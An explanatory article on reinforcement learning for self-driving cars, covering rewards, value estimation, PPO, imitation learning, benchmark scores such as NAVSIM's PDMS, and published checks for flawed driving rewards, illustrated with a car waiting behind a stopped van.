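# Why rewards are hard to write and values hard to estimate for self-driving cars

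## What reward, return and value mean for a driving policy

A self-driving car's policy is the function that takes in what the car observes (camera images, its own speed, the route ahead) and outputs a planned path or a steering and acceleration command. Engineers once wrote most of the policy by hand as rules, but in many current systems a neural network learns it. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded driving by people or another expert. In reinforcement learning, it tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

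That score is the reward. Most reinforcement-learning methods also need the value, which is a prediction of how much reward will follow from the car's current situation. In a game like Go, the reward can come from the rules, which determine who won, but traffic has no such rule. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that treatments of reinforcement learning often take the reward function as given, while in practice people rarely know the correct one.

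### A van in the lane

A self-driving car is on a two-way street with one lane in each direction, and a delivery van has stopped in its lane. To get past, the car has to cross the centre line, and another car is coming the other way. The policy can keep the car behind the van or steer it round.

The state is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, including where both cars are, how fast they are going, and whether the van's driver is about to pull away. The car's sensors never capture all of it, because the van hides part of the road and no camera shows what the van's driver intends. The policy therefore works from an observation, which is a partial view of the state. An action is whatever the policy outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that an action may be a manoeuvre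 such as yielding or changing lane, a planned path, or the steering angle and acceleration.

The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. Some randomness is useful during training, because a policy that always waited would never collect any evidence about pulling out. The sequence of states and actions that follows is a trajectory. (Driving researchers use the same word for the path a car plans over the next few seconds.)

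At every step the car receives a reward, a single number $r_t$. For this scene, suppose the reward is −1 for each second that passes, +20 for getting past the van and −1,000 for a collision, all numbers invented for illustration. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole drive. A car that waits and is past the van after twelve seconds gets a return of 20 − 12 = 8. One that pulls out at once and is past after five seconds gets 15. One that pulls out and crashes three seconds later gets −1,003.

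Most methods weight later rewards less. They multiply each reward by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return from time $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, treat the discount as a way to get steadier estimates rather than as part of the goal. A lower $\gamma$ removes noise from distant rewards, but it also distorts the objective, because consequences much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away count for almost nothing. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a reach of about 100 steps, or ten seconds. This seemingly harmless discount makes the car favor earlier rewards, since the +20 for clearing the van counts at 61% of its size if it is five seconds away and at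 30% if it is twelve seconds away.

The value of a state is the return to expect from it if the policy carries on as it is. The action value $Q$ is the same expectation once the car has committed to a particular action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that could happen next, including what the other driver does and the policy's own random choices. If we ignore the discount and assume that waiting always works while pulling out ends in a crash once in a hundred times, $Q$ is 8 for waiting and 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × (−1,003), or about 4.8, for pulling out. If the policy picks each action half the time, the value of the state is about 6.4.

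The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Waiting has an advantage of about +1.6 and pulling out one of about −1.6.

Nobody knows $V$ outside an invented example, so developers train a second network, the critic, to predict it from what the car observes. Li and colleagues say that pairing a policy (the "actor") with a critic is widely used for learning vehicle control.

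### The policy gradient and PPO

Write $\theta$ for the weights of the policy network. The policy gradient is the direction in which to nudge those weights so that the expected return goes up:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The second factor is the change in the weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage multiplies this change and sets its sign and strength, so the update makes an action more likely if it did better than the policy's average and less likely if it did worse.

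Replacing the advantage with the return of the whole drive would still make the formula point the right way on average. But that return also includes noise from events unrelated to the decision to pull out, such as a red light before the van and a cyclist two streets after it. Schulman and colleagues note that this noise gets worse as the time horizon grows. The advantage removes most of it if the advantage is estimated well.

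Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the best-known way of turning this formula into a training procedure. PPO and another algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, dominate recent reinforcement-learning work on motion planning. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a way to reuse each batch of experience for several updates. With the plain policy gradient, this often damages the policy, because the batch records how the old policy drove and is a poor guide to updating one that has changed a lot. PPO's training loop has four parts.

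1. **Drive.** Several copies of the simulator run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and store the states, actions and rewards.

2. **Score.** For each stored step, the algorithm estimates the advantage. In the simplest version, take a stretch of driving that ends at time $T$, and write $R_{t:T}$ for the discounted sum of the rewards that the car collected between step $t$ and that end. Then
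$$\hat A_t = R_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, V(s_T) - V(s_t)$$
The critic comes in twice. $V(s_t)$ is the result to beat, and $V(s_T)$ stands in for everything after the recording stops. If it stops while the car is still alongside the van, the critic's guess about the next few seconds decides whether pulling out gets a good score.

3. **Update the critic.** Training shrinks the squared difference between the critic's prediction and a target, which the algorithm computes from the rewards it collected.

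4. **Update the policy, within a clipped range.** Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the action divided by the old one. PPO maximises
$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$
with $\epsilon$ at, say, 0.2.

After several passes over the batch, the updated policy goes back out to drive.

In the blocked-lane example, the policy waited with probability 0.5 and waiting had a positive advantage, so the update makes waiting more likely. Once that probability reaches 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and clipping stops further increases from raising the objective. They can raise it again only after the policy has driven again and the new batch also favours waiting. The minimum in the formula makes the clip one-sided, so if an update has lowered a good action's probability, the objective still counts the full loss. The clip removes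 the incentive to leave the range but doesn't prevent the policy from leaving it.

Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot-control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped version with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the version with no limit on the update averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. None of the tasks involved traffic, so the results are evidence about the stability of the update but not about whether the critic can estimate values accurately in traffic. Some later methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drop the critic.

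### Why copying people falls short

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of human driving, which car companies have plenty of, and needs no reward or critic. At each recorded moment, training reduces the difference between what the policy would do and what the human did. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that networks that go straight from sensor input to a planned path still rely largely on imitation learning, and gives several reasons why it isn't enough.

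The oldest problem with imitating human drivers is that small errors compound. The policy learned from states that human drivers reached. A mistake puts it in a state they did not reach, where its next guess is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to PPO's clipping range.) In ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, with one error per thousand decisions, the expected number of errors would be 0.1 if they stayed independent. The worst case is ten, which some constructed problems reach.

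Recordings also contain few recoveries from mistakes, because competent drivers seldom find themselves half a metre too close to a van with the wheels pointing at it. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), in which the learned policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reached, and the policy retrains on the enlarged data. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to $T$, as long as the expert could have recovered from any one error within a few steps. They demonstrated it on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. With a real car, a half-trained policy could steer into oncoming traffic, so the method is mostly confined to simulators.

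The last problem with imitation would remain even if errors never accumulated. Imitation usually scores a plan by its distance from the human's path, so two plans can get the same score even when one is worse. Suppose the recorded driver passed the van with a metre to spare. Plans that leave half a metre and a metre and a half are equally far from the recording, but the first is more dangerous if a passenger opens the van's door. Yang and colleagues give the example of two trajectories with similar error, one smooth and the other full of needless hard braking and acceleration.

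This is why developers use post-training, which Yang and colleagues define as any refinement of the imitation-trained policy that uses supervision beyond the first stage. The extra signal may be corrections from a stronger teacher, rewards for sampled driving, or pairs of plans with one marked as better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs without first turning them into a reward. Yang and colleagues also include methods that leave the policy unchanged and choose among its plans while the car is driving. When a method does change the policy, developers often add a penalty for straying far from the imitation-trained version, so that the policy keeps the skills it already has.

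### Where developers test a policy

Tests differ in whether the car's decisions affect what happens next. An open-loop test shows the policy a recording and scores its plan, but the plan doesn't change the recording. If the human driver waited behind the van and the policy would have pulled out, the test can measure the distance between the two paths but not whether the oncoming driver would have braked. In a closed-loop test, the car moves, the other driver may respond, and the policy must act again on what it now observes. Only this kind of test can catch a policy that pulls out, hesitates and stops across the centre line. Pseudo-closed-loop tests approximate this with recorded data, using a follow-up view that depends on the policy's first plan.

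| Test bed | What it is | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA | An open-source driving simulator with artificial towns and traffic | Closed-loop |
| Bench2Drive | A benchmark inside CARLA with traffic that reacts; it reports a driving score and a success rate | Closed-loop |
| nuPlan | A planning benchmark from the company Motional, which turns recorded city drives into simulations | Open-loop and closed-loop modes |
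| NAVSIM | A benchmark on recorded scenes. In version 1 the policy plans once, and a simulation unrolls the plan for a few seconds while other traffic ignores it. Version 2 adds synthetic follow-up views | Version 1 close to open-loop, version 2 pseudo-closed-loop |
| Waymo's end-to-end dataset (WOD-E2E) | Recorded drives from Alphabet's robotaxi company, with ratings of trajectories by people | Open-loop |

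Yang and colleagues regard open-loop scores as supporting evidence at best for post-training, because post-training is meant to improve driving when the car's own actions affect what happens next.

### Saying what is wanted, and predicting it

Two things can go wrong in the blocked lane. The first is that the designer can choose the wrong reward. With a collision at −1,000, waiting is worth 8 and pulling out only 4.8. If the designer had written −100, pulling out would be worth 13.8, and a perfectly trained policy would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash to save seven seconds. PPO would optimise either reward equally well, so more training would not reveal the mistake.

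Now suppose that −1,000 is right. The car still has to learn that pulling out is worth 4.8 on average, even though 99 attempts in 100 return 15. A batch of fifty attempts contains no crash about 60% of the time. A critic trained on a crash-free batch with equal numbers of waits and attempts would estimate the value of the blocked lane at 11.5 instead of the true 6.4, and the update would make pulling out more likely. A better-written reward would not fix this. In real driving, crashes are far rarer than one in a hundred attempts, and feedback is slower. Knox and colleagues observe that much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes known only at its end, which may be minutes or hours after the decision that mattered.

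## Writing the reward

The invented reward for the blocked lane counted time, getting past the van, and collisions. For a real car, the designer has to choose which outcomes to count, how to measure each one, how to combine the measurements into one number, and whether to add hints that speed up learning.

### Which outcomes to count

Knox and colleagues list these outcomes of driving: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. If the designer leaves an outcome out of the reward, the policy will sacrifice it for the smallest gain in the others. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that published driving rewards often leave out comfort and consistently ignore fuel and cost.

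People also disagree about how much each outcome matters. The passenger stuck behind the van wants to get moving, the oncoming driver wants a clear lane, and the company that owns the car has to answer to a regulator. Knox and colleagues point out that the right balance differs between manufacturers, between regions, and even between contexts for the same car. A designer could write several rewards, or one that takes the context as an input. None of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed adapts to context.

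There is no accepted way to grade a reward. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward matches what the people affected want. Designers usually train a policy, watch it drive, and adjust the reward if the driving looks wrong. This makes it hard to tell a bad reward from bad training. If a car never passes a van, the reward may punish passing too much, or the car may not have learned how to pass.

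### Measuring each outcome

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, but then a scrape at walking pace gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, instead used a collision reward of $-1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is 4,500 at 2 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s.

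Neither penalty distinguishes a pass that misses the oncoming car by centimetres from one that leaves plenty of room. Designers can add a term for time to collision, which is how long two road users have before they hit each other if both keep their speed and direction. If the oncoming car is 60 metres away and the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds. The term lowers the reward whenever this time falls below a threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk like this one.

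Even progress can be hard to measure. A reward for speed also rewards driving fast in the wrong direction, and straight-line distance to the destination is misleading wherever the road bends. Distance along the route avoids both problems, but Knox and colleagues still object to it. They would much rather use a service that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start than one that always drops its passengers off halfway, though both make the same progress on average.

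For comfort, designers usually penalise strong acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Some penalise hard braking, even though the car should brake hard if a child runs out from behind a van. These measures also miss part of what passengers feel. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The car was always going to stop in time, but the passenger briefly wondered whether the driver had seen the danger.

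Legal penalties come as fines, lost time and occasionally prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) suggests measuring how badly the car breaks a rule, because it will sometimes have to break one. If the reward only records whether the car exceeded the speed limit, a car that has already done so has no reason to slow down. It has a reason if the penalty grows with the number of seconds above the limit, or with those seconds multiplied by the excess speed.

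### Weighted sums

Most of the driving rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed simply add the terms up. Others give each term a weight first:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{safety}} + w_2 r_{\text{progress}} + w_3 r_{\text{comfort}} + w_4 r_{\text{rules}}$$

Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the choice, because the units then make it. Progress in metres counts a thousand times as much as progress in kilometres. (Some critic-free training methods rescale each term separately for this reason.)

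A weighted sum fixes how much each aim counts against the others. In the invented reward, a collision counts as much as 1,000 seconds of waiting, on every road and in all weather. Abouelazm and colleagues note that designers have little to guide them when they tune such weights by hand, and that the best weights may change with the manoeuvre. An algorithm can learn the weights from recorded expert driving, but this takes a lot of computation and varied data.

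Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money so that the terms need no separate weights. Governments already price some of the hardest terms. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued small reductions in the risk of death at $11.6 million per statistical life. If the passengers' time is worth $20 an hour, the seven seconds that the car saves by pulling out are worth about four cents. That would justify an added risk of one death in roughly 300 million attempts, before counting injuries and damage. The collision penalty of 1,000 allowed a crash about once in 145 attempts. Using money makes the assumptions easier to check, but somebody still has to set a price on frightening a passenger.

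### Multiplying by safety gates

The PDM Score (PDMS) multiplies some terms instead of adding them. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, introduced it for version 1 of the benchmark of that name. They took it from a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model, which uses the same function to choose among its candidate paths. For a four-second plan, the score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

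NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. A zero in either term makes the whole score zero. EP is the car's progress along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits.

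Suppose the rule-based planner finds a safe way past the van. A policy that creeps forward and waits makes 20% of that progress and passes every other check, so it scores

$$\frac{5 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 1 + 2 \times 1}{12} = 0.667$$

A policy that pulls out close in front of the oncoming car gets full credit for progress but fails the time-to-collision check. It scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.583, so waiting scores higher. If the designer raises the weight on progress from 5 to 8, waiting scores 0.573 and the close pass 0.667. The close pass scores higher whenever the weight on progress is above 6.25.

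Dauner and colleagues took their weights from the planner and from a 2023 competition. They call the choice robust because the top three entries in their 2024 challenge would keep their ranks if all the weights were equal. But those ranks are based on scores averaged over thousands of scenes. A developer who trains on the score also needs it to rank different plans correctly within a scene, where a modest change in one weight can give the wrong plan the best score.

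The gates are also weaker than they look when the policy can't be sure what will happen, because multiplying by zero takes away only the score for that scene. Suppose pulling out scores 1 when it works and 0 when it ends in a crash. On average it beats the 0.667 for waiting as long as it crashes less than one time in three.

Version 2 of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS, which has the same structure but more terms. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) give the weights in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) defines the added terms.

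| Term | What it checks | PDMS | EPDMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No at-fault collision | The car causes no collision | Gate | Gate |
| Drivable area | The car stays on the road | Gate | Gate |
| Driving direction | The car doesn't drive against traffic | Not counted | Gate |
| Traffic lights | The car obeys signals | Not counted | Gate |
| Progress | Distance along the route | 5 | 5 |
| Time to collision | The car keeps a safety margin | 5 | 5 |
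| Lane keeping | The car doesn't stay far from the lane's centre for long | Not counted | 2 |
| Comfort | Acceleration and jerk stay within limits | 2 | 2 (as "history comfort") |
| Extended comfort | Successive plans don't differ abruptly in acceleration and jerk | Not counted | 2 |

The driving-direction gate matters for the blocked lane. It has no weight in version 1, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes, so crossing the centre line does not in itself lower the score. Suppose the car waits for a wide gap, passes the van safely, and spends long enough on the wrong side of the road to get 0 for direction. This pass would score a perfect 1 under PDMS but 0 under EPDMS, where waiting would score 0.75.

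Cao and colleagues added a filter for cases like this. If the human driver in the recording got 0 on a term, the policy gets 1 on that term whatever it did. One of their examples is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get around a static obstacle. With the filter, the safe pass scores at least 0.875 if the recorded driver also crossed over and got 0 for direction, but 0 if that driver waited. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide real failures, since human drivers also make dangerous mistakes.

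Even with the extra terms, a planner can score well while often failing a check that has a low weight. In March 2026, PDM-Closed had the highest score on the benchmark's set of difficult scenes. This version of the rule-based planner receives perfect information about its surroundings, yet it passed the extended comfort check in only 36% of the original scenes.

There is some evidence for multiplying. Cao and colleagues tried several ways of combining the scores from two successive four-second stretches of driving. The multiplied scores agreed better than the averaged ones with results from nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. But nuPlan's own score also multiplies penalties, so part of that agreement may come from the shared design.

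### Ranking the aims

Censi and colleagues rank the aims instead of setting exchange rates between them. They developed their method at nuTonomy, a self-driving company that used it to specify how its cars should behave. A *rule* scores how badly each possible outcome violates one requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. If the order is complete, the car compares outcomes on the most important rule first and moves to the next only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words.

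One of their examples closely resembles the blocked lane. A car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it inside the lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room, by a shorter or longer path. The top rule is to avoid being blocked, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank between them.

Squeezing past is best if staying in the lane ranks above clearance, and the shorter path across the boundary is best if clearance ranks higher. The designer can also leave the two rules unranked, and then neither option counts as better than the other. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because regulators could fix the priorities that matter to the public and leave developers to settle the rest.

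Stopping ranks last under either order because this small rulebook has no rule about oncoming traffic. A rule against collisions would have to go above the others. Censi and colleagues split that rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that the car causes above avoiding collisions that others cause. If the car can only hit the obstacle or swerve into an oncoming vehicle, it hits the obstacle.

Strict priority works badly when outcomes are uncertain. If the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, the car must wait even when pulling out would raise that probability by only one in a billion, so it may never pass the van. Designers can set a threshold below which differences in risk don't count. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning system that put four aims in strict order, each with a threshold that somebody had to tune by hand.

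Rulebooks can also reintroduce weights, because Censi and colleagues let designers merge rules of equal priority into a weighted sum. They are also hard to use for training, because PPO needs a number that it can add up and average, and a ranking doesn't provide one. nuTonomy paired its rulebooks with a planner that searches for the path with the least serious violations. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest rulebooks as a basis for better rewards, but leave this to future work.

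### Hints and how they go wrong

A reward based only on outcomes may give the policy little to learn from. If the car is rewarded only on arrival, a new policy that never arrives gets the same reward for its better attempts as for its worse ones. Designers therefore add shaping rewards for behaviour that they think leads to good driving. Knox and colleagues found shaping rewards in 13 of the 19 papers they examined.

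It is easy to think of a scene where each of the usual hints is wrong:

- **Stay in the centre of the lane.** The car should move over to leave room for a cyclist or an opening door.
- **Don't change lane.** Changing lane is sensible if the driver alongside is weaving.
- **Keep out of the opposite lane.** The car then can't get past the van.
- **Don't hesitate at a junction when you have right of way.** It should hesitate if another driver is about to run the stop sign.

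By this standard, the lane-keeping term in EPDMS is a hint as well.

The size of a hint matters as much as its direction. CIRL, a driving system from 2018, gave the same penalty, 100, for overlapping the opposite lane as for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. The car made a decision every tenth of a second. If the lane penalty applied at each step, four seconds alongside the van would add up to a penalty of 4,000 before discounting, forty times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

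Knox and colleagues distinguish this from a trade-off between real aims. Saving fuel can also conflict with avoiding a collision, but if both are weighted correctly, using more fuel to stay safe makes the drive better overall. Staying in the centre of the lane has no value of its own, so a policy that gives up safety for it only makes the drive worse.

One kind of hint does not change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives every state a number for how promising it looks. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

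$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor as in the return. Over a drive of $T$ steps, the discounted hints add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever a drive can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy that starts from the same state loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. $Q$ and $V$ both fall by $\Phi(s)$ in each state, which leaves the advantage unchanged.

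Suppose the designer wants to encourage the car to move up alongside the van. With an ordinary bonus of 5 for drawing level, the car can keep collecting 5 by dropping back and drawing level again. With a potential of 5 alongside the van and 0 behind it, and no discount, the car gains 5 when it draws level and loses 5 when it drops back.

The reward in the original 2017 paper on the CARLA simulator contains a similar term, though Knox and colleagues found that none of the papers they examined in detail discussed such guarantees. The term subtracts twice the change in the fraction of the car that overlaps the other lane. A car that crosses over completely loses 2 and gets 2 back when it returns, so apart from discounting, the term doesn't lower the total reward for passing the van, whereas CIRL's penalty is not reversed when the car returns.

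The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. The reward plus the hint would then average zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one, so the policy would get useful feedback at every step. But the designer doesn't know these values, which are what the critic has to learn. A rough guess can still help, and the proof shows that it won't change which policy is best. Training may still fail to find that policy, though, and the hint can't correct a mistake in the underlying reward.

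Knox and colleagues also suggest using shaping temporarily. A large collision penalty can teach a beginner policy never to move, because almost every attempt at driving ends in a crash. Training could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves.

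## Checking the reward

Training a policy to test its reward takes a lot of computing and can still leave the cause of bad driving unclear. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, most of which need only the reward's formula and some arithmetic. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while one that fails any of the last four may have one.

| Check | What the designer does | What to do if the reward fails |
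| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | Write the shaping separately, in a form that is known to be safe, or remove it |
| 2. Order of preference | Take two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and compare their returns | Change the reward until the order matches |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | Work out how often the car could crash before parking would return more | Change the reward to match the risk that people accept |
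| 4. Loopholes | Look for bad habits in a trained policy and see whether they raise the return | Stop rewarding the habit |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Compare the terms with a list of outcomes that matter | Add what is missing |
| 6. Redundant terms | Look for two terms that measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap |
| 7. Trial and error | Ask whether somebody tuned the reward until the policy drove well | Tune only the separate shaping, or change the reward only to measure outcomes better |
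| 8. Incomplete description | See whether the write-up gives the reward, discount, time step and conditions for ending a drive | Write out all four, with reasons |

Knox and colleagues tried the checks on 19 papers from 2017 to 2020. These included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for details the papers left out.

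### Shaping and the order of preference

To check for unsafe shaping, the designer goes through the reward term by term and separates outcomes from hints. For each hint, the designer then needs a guarantee, such as the potential-based form, or a good argument that it does no harm. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, including eight of the 13 that used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those two described training a car for a racing game. The developers reported that the car fell short of the best line partly because it always steered toward the middle of the track, which they had rewarded.

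Checking whether a reward ranks drives in the right order is easier, because people who can't put a number on a drive can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate returns for nine of the ten rewards, since a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return.

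For example, the reward in the original CARLA paper gives 1 for every metre along the route and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks the car. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues put the return at 501 for a drive that ends in a crash, 0 for staying parked, and 1,003 for arriving. Arriving returns twice as much as crashing, so the reward doesn't favour crashing on purpose, but it still favours driving over staying parked when the policy can't yet drive safely.

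These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths. Knox and colleagues often assumed a one-kilometre route because the papers didn't give a length. They expect other assumptions to lead to the same conclusions, which seems right given a gap as wide as 501 to 0.

The invented reward for the blocked lane passes the test only if the wait is short. Waiting for a gap returns 8, while a crash after three seconds returns −1,003. But the reward takes away 1 for every second, so a car that sits behind the van for 17 minutes without getting past does worse than one that crashes after three seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same fault in rewards that penalise delay, where a car stuck behind an obstacle may lose less by hitting it than by waiting.

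### How many crashes the reward allows

A reward can rank a guaranteed crash below parking and still allow far too many crashes. To test for this, the designer compares parking with a gamble between arriving safely and crashing, and finds the probability of crashing at which both have the same expected return.

Suppose a trip is 10 km long and the car earns 10 per kilometre, so a safe trip returns 100 and staying parked returns 0. With a collision penalty of 20, a crash halfway returns 50 − 20 = 30. This is more than the return for staying parked, so this reward also fails the simpler test.

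With a penalty of 1,000, the crash returns −950. If $p$ is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking are equal when

$$100p - 950(1-p) = 0$$

This gives $p \approx 0.905$, or 9.5 safe trips for every crash. The car covers 95 km on the safe trips and 5 km on the trip that ends in a crash, so driving has a higher return than parking as long as the car crashes less than once per 100 km.

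The length of the trip drops out of the calculation. If the car earns $k$ per kilometre, loses $C$ for a collision, and gets 0 for staying parked, it breaks even when its earnings between crashes equal the penalty. The break-even distance is

$$D = \frac{C}{k}$$

At 10 per kilometre, a standard of one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of 10 million.

Penalizing the car for staying parked lowers the standard. Suppose the designer subtracts 100 for every trip the car fails to make. With the original penalty still at 1,000, the break-even distance falls from 100 km to 47.5 km, because staying parked now scores lower and bad driving can more easily beat it. A penalty for delay or for running out of time can have this effect without the designer noticing.

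Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even distance for the two rewards that had scored the crash lower than parking. It was about 1 km for LeTS-Drive, whose collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, and 0.11 km for a system that crosses junctions. For comparison, they estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than that driver. Under the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, driving would still score higher than parking if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver.

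The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two systems. They drove routes of roughly 20 and 40 metres through junctions and crowds, which are more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary road, and the police never hear about many minor collisions. Still, these differences seem unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

### Penalties that teach the car not to move

Researchers have a reason to keep collision penalties small, since a heavy one can teach a policy early in training never to move. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) similarly warns that if its penalty for straying more than two metres from the centre of the lane is excessive, the car tends to wait for the episode to run out. The paper's collision penalty is much larger, at 200, but the car earns about that much reward in 25 steps at the target speed of 8 metres per second.

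*DriveMind* (2025) reports the problem in rewards it used for comparison. When the reward was only a collision penalty, PPO settled on policies that barely moved. That result is little help in deciding how large a penalty should be, because the car earned nothing for driving and even a tiny penalty would have made standing still the best policy. A reward for smooth driving matches the objection more closely. It often made the car too cautious because the safety penalties outweighed everything else.

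Knox and colleagues answer that how large a penalty stops a car from moving depends on how well it already drives. With a reward of 10 per kilometre, a beginner that crashes every 500 metres earns 5 between crashes, so any crash penalty above 5 makes parking the better choice. A policy that drives 100 km between crashes earns 1,000, so it still gains by driving if the penalty is just under 1,000. A fixed penalty small enough to keep a beginner driving is therefore far too small once it drives well.

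Besides raising the penalty gradually during training, they suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, which imitation learning could provide. They leave it to future work to show that this is practical. Penalties in the millions would also make returns much noisier.

### Loopholes and warning signs

A designer usually needs a trained policy to find a loophole in the reward. When the policy has a bad habit, the designer estimates the return of a drive with the habit and of the same drive without it. If the drive with the habit has the higher return, the reward is encouraging the habit. The classic case is a car that drives in circles because it gets a reward for progress on every lap.

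Some loopholes are harder to spot. The rewards listed in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, include a small bonus for every time step without a collision. If the bonus is 0.1 and there are ten time steps a second, dawdling for an extra minute adds 60 to the car's total reward, unless another term penalises the delay.

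Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the published driving rewards. They suspect the designers had already caught any by trial and error. All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward had adjusted its weights or terms until the policy drove well enough.

Tuning the reward this way can hide problems as well as remove them. The finished reward suits the algorithm, simulator and training length used during tuning, and nobody knows how it will behave with others. Designers often train for longer after settling on a reward, which gives the policy more time to exploit flaws that did not appear in the shorter runs. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward was fitted to one of them.

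The designer finds the other warning signs by reading the reward and its description, looking for missing outcomes and for redundant terms, which count the same harm twice. If the reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs, for example, it counts crash damage to the car twice. These two terms overlap only in part, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

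Only one of the ten papers gave the full reward, discount, time step and conditions for ending a drive. These details change what the reward means. A penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 per second at ten steps a second, but only 0.5 per second at five.

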